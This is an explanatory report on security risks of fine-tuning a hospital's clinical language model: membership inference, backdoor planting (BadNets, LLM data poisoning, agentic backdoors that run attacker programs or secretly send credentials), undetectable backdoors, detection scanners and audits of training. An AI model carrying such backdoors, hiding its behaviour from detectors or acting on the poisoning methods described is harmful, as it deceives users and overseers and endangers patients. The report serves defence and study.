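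Researchers have often tested LiRA on sets of records in which half were training members. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, repeated the tests on image and shopping data with members making up 10% or less. They also set the threshold using only the reference models, since a real attacker doesn't know which records the target model was trained on. Precision often fell from nearly perfect to much lower levels. The lists of flagged records also changed considerably when the researchers retrained the models, although the ranking of records by likelihood ratio was more stable.

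The attack is also becoming easier to run. *AttackPilot* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that carried out membership inference, model extraction and other attacks on 20 image classifiers for about $0.63 a run in AI usage charges. Its membership tests were on average only 1% less accurate than a human expert's. However, the researchers had given the agent ready-made scripts and data resembling the targets' training images. One model the agent extracted classified only 52.5% of images correctly in a ten-class test, though the expert's copy scored 46%.

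#### The dispute over language models

Researchers disagree about how well membership inference works on large language models. Some studies reported an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.8, meaning that a random member of the training data scores higher than a random non-member about 80% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. But these studies used text from before the model's training cutoff as members and newer text as non-members, so a test could score well by picking up differences between older and newer writing. In fairer comparisons, the same kinds of test often barely beat guessing.

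Those tests avoided reference models because training even one large language model is expensive. To find out whether this explained the weak results, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights. With 128 reference models, LiRA beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the target had trained for one pass over a dataset of typical size. More passes made the attack stronger, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million weights from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

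Membership inference can work on language models, but even the strong version performs poorly under ordinary conditions and takes a lot of compute. Nobody has shown how it performs on models a hundred times larger than those tested.

Membership inference also differs from extraction, which recovers the records themselves. Of the 1,000 records that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the 140-million-weight model's training data, 713 were. Hayes and colleagues could not practically extract any of them. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An attacker may therefore be able to tell that a patient's note was in the training data even if the model never repeats it.

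### What adapters and checkpoints may add

The expense of training reference models is a much smaller obstacle when the target is a fine-tuned model. Dana-Farber's largest model took an hour to fine-tune, so 128 reference versions would take about five days on one machine. Fine-tuning versions of the hospital's 70-billion-weight model would take longer, but would still cost very little compared with training a large model from scratch. The attacker would also need notes similar to the hospital's, which may be harder to obtain than the computing time.

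An adapter gives the thief a simpler comparison as well. Anyone who has it can run the public base model with and without it and calculate

P(text | base model with adapter) / P(text | base model alone)

The ratio separates the effect of the hospital's data from what the base model learned earlier, so a high ratio means fine-tuning made the text more likely. It doesn't prove the text was in the training set, because the adapter also makes other notes in the hospital's style more likely. To rule out similar style as the explanation, the thief would have to compare the ratio with those of similar notes known not to be in the training set.

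Old checkpoints let the thief make such comparisons over time. If a note's loss drops sharply between two checkpoints, the training job may have processed the note during that interval. Hayes and colleagues found that examples from late in training were generally easier to identify than earlier ones, which models tend to forget. An abandoned checkpoint could therefore expose some records more clearly than the finished model does. Their experiments did not cover adapters or series of checkpoints, so the risks from both are plausible but unmeasured. The hospital can reduce the checkpoint risk by deleting checkpoints when the job ends.

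### What differential privacy guarantees and costs

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let *D* and *D*′ be two training sets that differ in a single record. A training method is differentially private if, for any set *S* of possible models,

P(training on *D* gives a model in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(training on *D*′ gives a model in *S*) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how much each record can influence a correction to the model's weights during training, then adds random noise.

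The guarantee applies to every membership test, including ones that nobody has invented yet. If δ is small enough to ignore, a test that wrongly flags a share *F* of non-members can detect at most e^ε × *F* of the members. With ε = 1 and *F* = 0.1%, that is about 0.27%, compared with 10% in the earlier example. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, a positive result would then be right less than 3% of the time. With ε = 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, so the guarantee puts no limit on detection at that error rate. An actual attack might still detect far fewer members than the formula allows.

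The hospital also has to decide whether a record means a note or a patient. Dana-Farber's 487 notes came from 157 patients, about three each. If the guarantee covers a single note with ε = 1, a patient with three notes gets a weaker guarantee of ε = 3, which raises the limit on detection from 0.27% to about 2%. Capping the influence of each patient instead of each note would solve this, but it requires more noise for the same ε.

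Jebreel and Sánchez say in general terms that the method requires considerably more computation and makes the model less accurate, which has discouraged companies from using it. Accuracy usually falls most with small datasets, because hiding one note among 487 takes more noise than hiding one among millions. A less accurate clinical model can itself harm patients.

Ordinary measures against overfitting, such as stopping training early, have much smaller drawbacks. In Jebreel and Sánchez's tests, a combination of these measures significantly weakened LiRA without making the models less useful, but they don't guarantee protection for any individual patient. The hospital could also remove names and record numbers from the notes before fine-tuning, which would make any passage the model reproduces harder to connect to a person.

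Unlike those measures, DP-SGD keeps its guarantee even if a thief has every checkpoint from the run, because the proof assumes that the attacker sees each noisy correction. DP-SGD does not protect the original notes, which an intruder with access to the bucket can read.

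## How a hostile trainer plants a backdoor: the BadNets study

An intruder who can alter the hospital's model, not just copy it, could change the answers its clinicians receive. The intruder could plant a backdoor that leaves the model's summaries accurate until a note contains a chosen phrase. *BadNets*, a 2017 paper by Gu and colleagues, treats a hired trainer as a possible attacker and explains how a backdoored model can still pass its customer's tests.

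### What the customer can check

The customer gives the trainer the training data and the network's architecture (the number, size and type of its layers) and gets back a trained network *F*. The customer accepts *F* only if its accuracy *A* on the held-out examples, *D*_valid, reaches a threshold *a*. The threshold may come from a service agreement, the customer's knowledge of the task, or a simpler model the customer trained.

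A hostile trainer wants a network *F*_bad that meets two conditions. It must pass the customer's test, even though the trainer has never seen the held-out examples:

*A*(*F*_bad, *D*_valid) ≥ *a*

It must also give the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present. Let *P*(*x*) be 1 if the input *x* contains the trigger and 0 if it does not, let *l*(*x*) be the answer the attacker wants, and let *F*_honest be the network that an honest trainer would have returned. Then for every *x* with *P*(*x*) = 1,

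*F*_bad(*x*) = *l*(*x*) ≠ *F*_honest(*x*)

The customer's test measures only the first condition. If a share *q* of the held-out examples contains the trigger, the measured accuracy is

(1 − *q*) × (accuracy on clean inputs) + *q* × (accuracy on triggered inputs)

The trainer picks a trigger that almost never appears in ordinary data, so few or none of the held-out examples contain it. Even if 5 of 10,000 held-out images happened to contain the trigger and the network got all five wrong, its score would fall by only 0.05 percentage points. Holding back more examples from the same source doesn't help, because the trigger is just as rare in them. The customer would have to test inputs containing the trigger, which only the trainer knows.

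The trainer may add examples to the training data, change settings such as the learning rate, or set weights by hand, but can't change the architecture, because the customer specified it. The trainer therefore can't attach a second network to detect the trigger, and has to find weights that make the customer's network both perform its intended task and detect the trigger.

### Digits and road signs

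The researchers planted the backdoor mainly by poisoning the training data. They copied a random sample of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave the copies false labels and trained the network on both the originals and the copies. The originals kept their correct labels, so the network still learned the real task. It also learned to recognise the trigger, because doing so reduced its errors on the copies.

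The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, on which the honestly trained network was 99.5% accurate. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom-right corner, which is always dark in the original images. The team tried all 90 ways of making one digit read as another. The backdoored networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above the honestly trained network's. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. In another version, the trigger made the network read each digit as the next one up, and the attack failed on 0.56% of triggered images.

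The attack worked when triggered copies made up 10% of the training set. A larger share made the trigger more reliable but also caused more errors on clean images, so an attacker has a reason to use few. Some runs worked only after the team changed the training settings, which an attacker who can only add data couldn't do. But the digit attack doesn't seem to depend on changing them. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) repeated it on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, using simpler models such as logistic regression. The attack succeeded on at least 96.7% of triggered images in every test, and accuracy on clean digits changed by no more than 1.15 percentage points.

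The second experiment used 8,612 images of American road signs in three classes. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The false labels trained the network to classify a stop sign with a trigger as a speed-limit sign.

| Network | Clean stop signs correct | Clean speed-limit signs correct | Clean warning signs correct | Average on clean signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
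|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 89.7% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 90.0% | Not applicable |
| Yellow square | 87.8% | 82.9% | 93.3% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 88.4% | 76.3% | 91.4% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 89.9% | 84.7% | 93.1% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

All three backdoored networks have about the same average accuracy as the honest one. But the bomb network is 12 points less accurate on speed-limit signs, which a customer could have caught by setting a separate threshold for each class. The flower network would have been much harder to reject.

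The team also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near its office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that the trigger can work outside the dataset, but not how often it would.

### Retraining on Swedish signs

Many customers download a trained model and adapt it, as the hospital did with Llama. In the third experiment, an imaginary customer downloaded the backdoored American network and adapted it to Swedish signs. The customer retrained the last layers on clean images and left the earlier, image-processing layers unchanged.

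The adapted network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger, a drop of 13.3 points. The trigger lowered the accuracy of a network without the backdoor only from 72.7% to 70.2%, so the backdoor had survived retraining in a weaker form. It no longer produced a particular answer, which would have been difficult anyway because the Swedish signs had different classes.

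The larger figure in the paper's abstract, a 25% drop in accuracy, comes from a strengthened version of the attack. The team found groups of neurons in the American network that became active only when the trigger was present, and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20. After retraining on Swedish signs, this version scored 45.1% on triggered signs, about 25 points below the honest network's 70.2%. It also scored 68.3% on clean signs, 4.4 points below the honest network, so a careful customer would have had a better chance of rejecting it. Multiplying the weights by 100 lowered accuracy to 30.8% on triggered signs and 59.4% on clean ones.

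The hospital's fine-tuning resembles this experiment because LoRA also leaves the original weights unchanged. A backdoor in the base model would remain, although the adapter might happen to counteract it. Retraining every layer might remove more of a backdoor, but BadNets did not test this.

Gu and colleagues also examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular source of trained image models. Of its 39 models, 22 had no published fingerprint for checking the download. Another model's fingerprint did not match its file, probably because someone had updated the file and forgotten to change the fingerprint. None of the 24 user comments on that model mentioned the mismatch.

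### From a dishonest trainer to an intruder

The study involved no cloud breach or data theft. The researchers trained every network themselves and acted as both trainer and customer, so their results don't measure how often real providers or intruders plant backdoors. They used small image classifiers, not language models.

The threat model applies equally when the provider is honest but an intruder controls the training job. The intruder can change the examples, the code, the settings and the finished weights before the customer receives the network, and the network still passes the customer's test. The taxonomy of attacks published by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, supports this reading. It lists control of the training data, the labels, the model and the source code as separate capabilities. NIST also says that control of the source code can be enough for a backdoor, particularly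 when training is outsourced.

In the hospital's pipeline, an intruder's powers would depend on which permissions they had obtained.

| Intruder's access | Examples | Labels | Code and settings | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the training job | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write access to the notes and labels | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Write access to the notes only | Yes | No | No | No |
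| Read and write access to the saved adapter | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ability to publish text that a model developer later collects | A tiny share | None to change | No | No |

The first row matches the powers of the dishonest trainer in *BadNets*. An intruder with access only to the adapter is nearly as dangerous, because they could copy it, train the copy on poisoned examples on their own machine and replace the original with it. The signature check that would have stopped the swaps in Hawkins's test and *Pickle in the Middle* would also stop this swap. It would not stop an intruder who controlled the training job, because the hospital's signing service would sign whatever that job produced.

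Unlike a dishonest provider, an intruder risks being noticed by the provider's staff and having the next scheduled training run replace the altered weights with clean ones. But an intruder may be able to see the held-out examples, which the paper's trainer could not. If the training job's account can read them, the intruder can check that the backdoored model will pass evaluation before handing it over. This is another reason to give the evaluation job its own account.

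People with inside access may already have tampered with training jobs. In October 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who it alleged had "maliciously interfered" with model training (Fortune, 2024). The company sued the intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) over changes to code in June and July of that year, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). ByteDance said the interference affected one research project and none of its official ones. The intern denied wrongdoing and blamed another intern, according to Marketing-Interactive. ByteDance alleged sabotage by an insider, with no mention of a backdoor or an outside intruder.

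### Poisoning with data alone

An attacker who can only add training data has to stay hidden from the people who run the training. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most studies of such attackers therefore assume that they poison 5% of the data or less, whereas a malicious model builder could poison all of it. Even a small percentage is a lot of text for a large language model. A model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion tokens. At 1,680 tokens per document, poisoning 0.1% of that would take

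0.001 × 260,000,000,000 ÷ 1,680 ≈ 155,000 documents

If attackers needed a fixed percentage, larger models would be safer because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on an amount of text suited to its size. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

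The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The extra clean data made little difference to the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

Gibberish is convenient to study because researchers can measure it during training, but it is of limited use to most attackers. Commercial models are also trained further before release to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and the study did not test whether the backdoor would survive this further training. In a separate experiment that taught a model to switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

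#### Harmful actions need more documents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the later training stages. Their backdoor was meant to make an agent run a program chosen by the attacker. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on text that contained 0.1% poison, then turned each into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer, using only clean data in the later stages.

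One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every triggered request. The largest agent took the harmful action at least once on 92.7% of requests, compared with 51.9% for the mid-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. On a single attempt, the largest agent took it about 51% of the time. A rare string of symbols worked much less well as a trigger, producing the harmful action on only 10.5% of requests over 32 attempts. The backdoored models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

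At 0.1%, the poison came to roughly 500,000 documents. The team also tried 250 documents in five runs with different model sizes and triggers, and the attack never worked. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest agent took the harmful action on 1.4% of requests over 32 attempts. The 250-document result therefore applies to one simple behaviour and isn't a general threshold. More complicated behaviours may take many more documents.

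Planting a backdoor through fine-tuning takes fewer examples, at least for a publisher who controls the whole process. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) acted as a publisher who releases a useful agent with a backdoor. Once the date given to the agent reached a chosen year, it carried out the user's request but also sent the user's credentials to the attacker, without mentioning this in its reply. The finished models did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. In 161 training runs on the smaller of two models, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. The backdoor became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

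The clean examples kept the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors fired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority. A publisher can easily supply enough of both, so needing both is a much smaller obstacle for a publisher than it would be for an outsider.

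These two studies also show that a backdoor's trigger can be something that appears without the attacker doing anything, such as a date or an ordinary file path. In the hospital's case, it could be the name of a drug. This weakens the common reassurance that an attacker must control the finished model's inputs as well as the training data. NIST describes backdoor poisoning as requiring both, because the attacker has to supply the trigger.

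#### Which examples, and what surrounds them

The risk also depends on which poisoned examples an attacker uses, not just how many. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights in three attack settings. Within each setting, they kept the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples the same, and changed only which poisoned examples they used. Attack success rates ranged from 3% to 80% across the settings. A defender who tests a few random sets could therefore conclude that an attack is harmless when a better-chosen set would work.

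Finding a strong set of examples takes many trial runs, since examples that work well separately may be redundant together. The researchers used a few hundred runs to train a program that predicts which sets will succeed. Someone who controls a training job could run these trials on the real model, though hundreds of extra runs would be easy to notice. An outsider would have to use a similar model, which is possible if the victim starts from a public one such as Llama.

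Adding clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning*, with an experiment much like the one in *BadNets*. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new images of those four digits, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training data, that rose to 60.5%.

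The explanation can be put as a small regression problem. Let *u* be how strongly the network associates the label 7 with the shapes of the digits 0 to 4, and *v* how strongly it associates the label with the patch. In the poisoned images, the shapes and the patch always appear together, so those images establish only that

*u* + *v* = 1

The network can satisfy this by relying mostly on the shapes, but then the patch has little effect on other digits. The clean images show the same shapes with correct labels, so they require *u* = 0, which leaves *v* = 1 and forces the network to rely on the patch.

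The same thing happened in language models. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 poisoned number lists never responded in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, it responded in German to 72% of prompts containing the trigger name, even though none of the lists contained German. An auditor who trained a model on the suspicious examples alone would have found nothing wrong. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, as a hospital's ordinary notes would resemble altered ones.

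### Getting poisoned text into the training data

An outsider who publishes text online doesn't know whether a developer will collect it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for comments on web pages, using saved copies so as not to post anything on real sites. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Software that extracts the text of a page kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor-quality pages. The overall chance was therefore

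0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

To get 250 documents into the training data, an attacker would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages. Automation makes that feasible, but the estimate is based on one public set of filters and does not account for sites that block automated comments.

Graf and colleagues also tested whether such comments would affect a model, using text that favoured one company over a competitor. With 0.1% poison, a model with 1.3 billion weights chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean instructions, the difference fell to 2.6 points. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept more of its bias, with the difference falling from 18.6 points to 7.4. Hu and colleagues' attack, by contrast, worked better on larger models after the later training. The studies used different behaviours, documents and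 training methods, and neither tested a model with more than 4 billion weights, so they do not establish how well poison survives in the largest commercial models.

Developers can reduce the risk by removing comments before training, or by comparing copies of a page from different dates and treating newly added text with more suspicion. Hu and colleagues doubt that filters can catch everything, because their poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing. They also recommend limiting what an agent may do on a user's computer, so any backdoor that gets through can do less harm.

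A hospital has more control over its data than a developer who collects text from the web. Having only 487 notes offers little reassurance, though. *SilentCall* needed 750 poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which 100 were enough to make a smaller language model treat chosen phrases as negative. The nurse practitioners who labelled the notes might have noticed 100 altered ones, but only if the intruder had changed them before the review. The hospital could record a fingerprint of every note and label as soon as the review ends, store the fingerprints where the training account can't write to them, and refuse to train on any file that no longer matches.

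## Checking a model that someone else trained

Even if the fingerprints for the notes and labels match, an intruder who controlled the training job could have interfered afterwards. When the adapter comes back, the hospital can inspect it for a backdoor or ask for evidence of how the provider trained it. A customer who holds the weights can run the model in private and study its internal calculations as well as its answers, which are all that a customer of an inference API sees.

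### Searching for the trigger

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion (50,000³) possible three-token trigger phrases, so nobody can try them all. Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, narrows the search by looking for traces that a backdoor leaves in the model.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft. It relies on memorization, because backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned examples they learned from. The scanner works in four steps:

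1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings.
2. It picks out strings of characters that recur in those outputs.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the model ignore the question, give a more predictable answer and depart from its usual one.
4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them sharply changes its behaviour.

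The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it can be enough to set off the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The team also ran two detectors from 2025, BAIT and ICLScan, on the fixed-sentence models. Among Llama models with 8 billion weights, BAIT caught 77%, ICLScan 42% and the new scanner 83%. The team did not test the scanner against attackers who knew how it worked, and warns that such an attacker could train the backdoor to ignore inputs that only nearly match its trigger.

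The scanner also depends on the model leaking its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked this on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. The test used one sampling setting, so it was not a full trial of the scanner, but a model probably leaks much less about its trigger when the trigger is a theme instead of a fixed phrase.

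A customer who can only send queries has a harder job. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed models' answers back to them as new prompts. Across six models, this found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, with 2 false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models. If the rounds were independent, a tester would need about 105 of them for a 90% chance of finding a trigger:

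1 − (1 − 0.0216)¹⁰⁵ ≈ 90%

In the same number of rounds, a clean model would have about a 16% chance of raising a false alarm.

False alarms are hard to avoid because clean models also have odd weaknesses. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in a 2023 competition, finding some string that produced a given harmful output was much easier than recovering the trigger the organisers had planted. The US intelligence research agency IARPA met the same problem in its multi-year TrojAI programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls these weaknesses "natural" trojans, which models acquire by learning false shortcuts from ordinary data.

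### Reading weights and activations

A customer can also look for a backdoor without running the suspect model. The hospital is well placed to do this because it has the original Llama weights, and its adapter records exactly what fine-tuning changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly such a change acts on each token in the vocabulary. If Δ*W* is the change to a weight matrix and *x* is the list of numbers that represents a token at that layer, the token's score is

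*s* = ‖Δ*W* *x*‖

that is, the size of the change's effect on that token. Some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning, so Khilar compares each score with the same token's scores in at least five clean fine-tuned models. The token that stands out most is the suspect.

In two models with roughly 360 million weights each, this method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then played an attacker who knew the formula and penalised high scores during training. The method failed on both backdoors tested, which still worked every time, and the models were as accurate as before. Khilar fine-tuned all the transformer layers rather than a low-rank adapter like the hospital's.

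*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of each update's weight changes. The language model flagged 40 of 47 updates with a backdoor that redirected web addresses, and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the instructions described the redirect as intended, it flagged only 1 of the 47. A customer who uses such a reviewer should write the instructions themselves rather than rely on the trainer's description of the job.

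Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis works best on small models and gets much worse on large ones. Trigger inversion did better as models grew, but it takes far more computing. TrojAI did little work on models with more than 7 billion weights, and the hospital's model has ten times that many.

Activation analysis looks at a model while it runs. Each layer turns the prompt into a list of numbers, its activations *a*. A linear probe computes

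*w*·*a* + *c*

and raises an alarm if the result is above a threshold. Researchers choose *w* by comparing activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that reached an AUC above 0.99 on deliberately backdoored models, even when the contrasting prompts did not contain the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. But the internal features that detected a trigger did not always control the behaviour, so switching them off would not reliably disable the backdoor.

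A probe can raise an alarm only when the trigger is in the prompt, so it is more useful for monitoring a live service than for deciding whether to accept a model. The detector in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) wrongly flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of inputs to clean models. For a service that processes 1,000 notes a day, that would mean 52 to 76 false alarms daily. The detector withstood one informed attack on a model with 8 billion weights. When the attacker trained the model to hide the shift in its predictions that revealed the trigger, the backdoor disappeared too.

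### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that better detectors can't solve the whole problem. Their main construction uses a digital signature, the tool publishers use to sign model files. The attacker keeps the private key and hides the signature check inside a classifier.

In their example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. Divide each application into its main content *m* and some details *z* that hardly matter, such as the last digits of the amount. If *h* is the honest classifier, with answers +1 and −1, the backdoored one computes

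*h*_bad(*m*, *z*) = −*h*(*m*, *z*) if *z* is a valid signature of *m*, and *h*(*m*, *z*) otherwise

The attacker can reverse the decision on any application by signing it. Anyone else who found an input on which the two classifiers differed would have forged a signature. Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography also depends on the assumption that such functions exist.

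The result applies to any classifier, but only against testers who can do no more than send queries and see the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone reading the weights. That person still could not find an input that triggers the check, but spotting the check would be reason enough to reject the model.

Their result for testers who can see all the weights is narrower. It covers random Fourier features, a method that fills one layer with random weights, applies a cosine to each output and trains only the final layer. The attacker follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to an input shifts each cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the classifier's answer. Distinguishing these weights from properly random ones would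 require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. A similar result covers another kind of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this proof needs weights from a known random distribution, which a pre-trained model doesn't have. Later work used indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that is still impractical, to extend the result to language models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that some deep networks can contain backdoors that a tester could not detect even with unlimited computing power.

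All these attackers set the weights or the random numbers themselves. Khilar cites an argument that an attacker who can only poison the data can't do the same, because training can't produce a trigger check that is too hard to learn from examples. If that is right, someone who altered the hospital's notes could not have planted a signature check, but someone who controlled the training job might have.

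### Weakening a backdoor without finding it

A customer may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one, but the obvious method, further training, is unreliable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any neural network with one extra layer so that ordinary further training leaves it unchanged. A customer would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect, but more conventional backdoors can also survive further training. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models, and training on adversarial prompts made the backdoors harder to detect.

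Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the answers. This disrupts a trigger that depends on tiny changes, under three conditions:

- The correct answer must not change much between similar inputs.
- The noise must be much larger than the attacker's changes.
- The attacker must not be able to respond with larger changes that nobody notices.

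Noise suits loan amounts and images better than clinical notes, where changing one word can change the diagnosis.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) uses a different kind of randomness. Suppose that the correct answer *f* is a linear function with no constant term, and that the model is right on nearly all inputs. The customer picks a random *r* and computes

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

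Each of the two queries looks random by itself, so neither is likely to contain the trigger. The method also works for polynomials and one other family of functions, but summarising a patient's history is not close to any of these.

Methods for language models have no such proofs. *BackFlush* (2026) cut the success rate of backdoors from 95–99% to less than 1% for triggers made of typos, repeated words, phrases and patterns. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal unsolved, because a defender can't be sure nothing is left.

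### Re-running part of the training

A customer can check the training itself instead of the finished model. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that the trainer keep a log of checkpoints and the examples used between them. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the steps to the next and compares the result *W*′ with the logged weights *W*. The log passes if

‖*W*′ − *W*‖ ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. Honest runs need some tolerance because computers round numbers, so the order of addition matters. In a common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. GPUs add many numbers in parallel, and different models of GPU may add them in different orders.

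A dishonest trainer can exploit the tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presented attacks that always produce a false log that passes the check. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that a successful forgery could give one model two valid logs that list different training examples. A provider could then show the hospital a log that omits the poisoned notes.

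Newer systems remove the tolerance by making the calculation repeat exactly. In Xia, Xu and Wang's *ReplayAudit* (2026), the provider commits to a record of every fine-tuning step before the auditor picks steps at random to repeat. If *k* of *N* steps are false and the auditor picks *s*, the chance of picking at least one false step is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Checking 10 steps out of 200 finds a single false one 5% of the time, and at least one of ten 41% of the time. The 100 poisoned examples that were enough in some earlier work would fit into four batches of 32. Ten checks would hit one of those batches about 19% of the time, or somewhat more often in practice, because each check also repeats the steps since the last checkpoint.

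ReplayAudit exactly reproduced 2,100 training steps on models with 7 billion to 14 billion weights. In a full test on a 7-billion-weight model, a random audit caught a false record that the researchers had planted. Making training exactly repeatable slowed it by 13% to 50% at that size, and the auditor needs the same type of GPU and the same software used in training. Favoring steps with unusual records cut the audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but increased it by 38% in a test with skipped updates, which looked normal in the records.

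Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed the need for matching hardware by fixing the order of every addition. Anyone can repeat a training step of their 1.61-billion-weight model on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU or an Apple computer and get identical results. To check the whole run, volunteers would have to divide the steps among themselves. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, added signed records and random replays to training, which increased training time by at most 19% on a model of about 2 billion weights. Their practical version assumes that the trainer can't tamper with a disguised program running on the trainer's own machine, which is a strong assumption if the provider is hostile.

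*Verde* (2025) has two or more providers run the same training. If their results differ, a referee narrows the dispute to one step, then to one operation, and reruns only that operation. The customer pays for the training at least twice, and the method works only if at least one provider is honest.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider convince a customer that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or weights. The customer can check the proof quickly, but the provider has to express the whole calculation as equations. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer, because training is long and often random, and each step depends on the one before.

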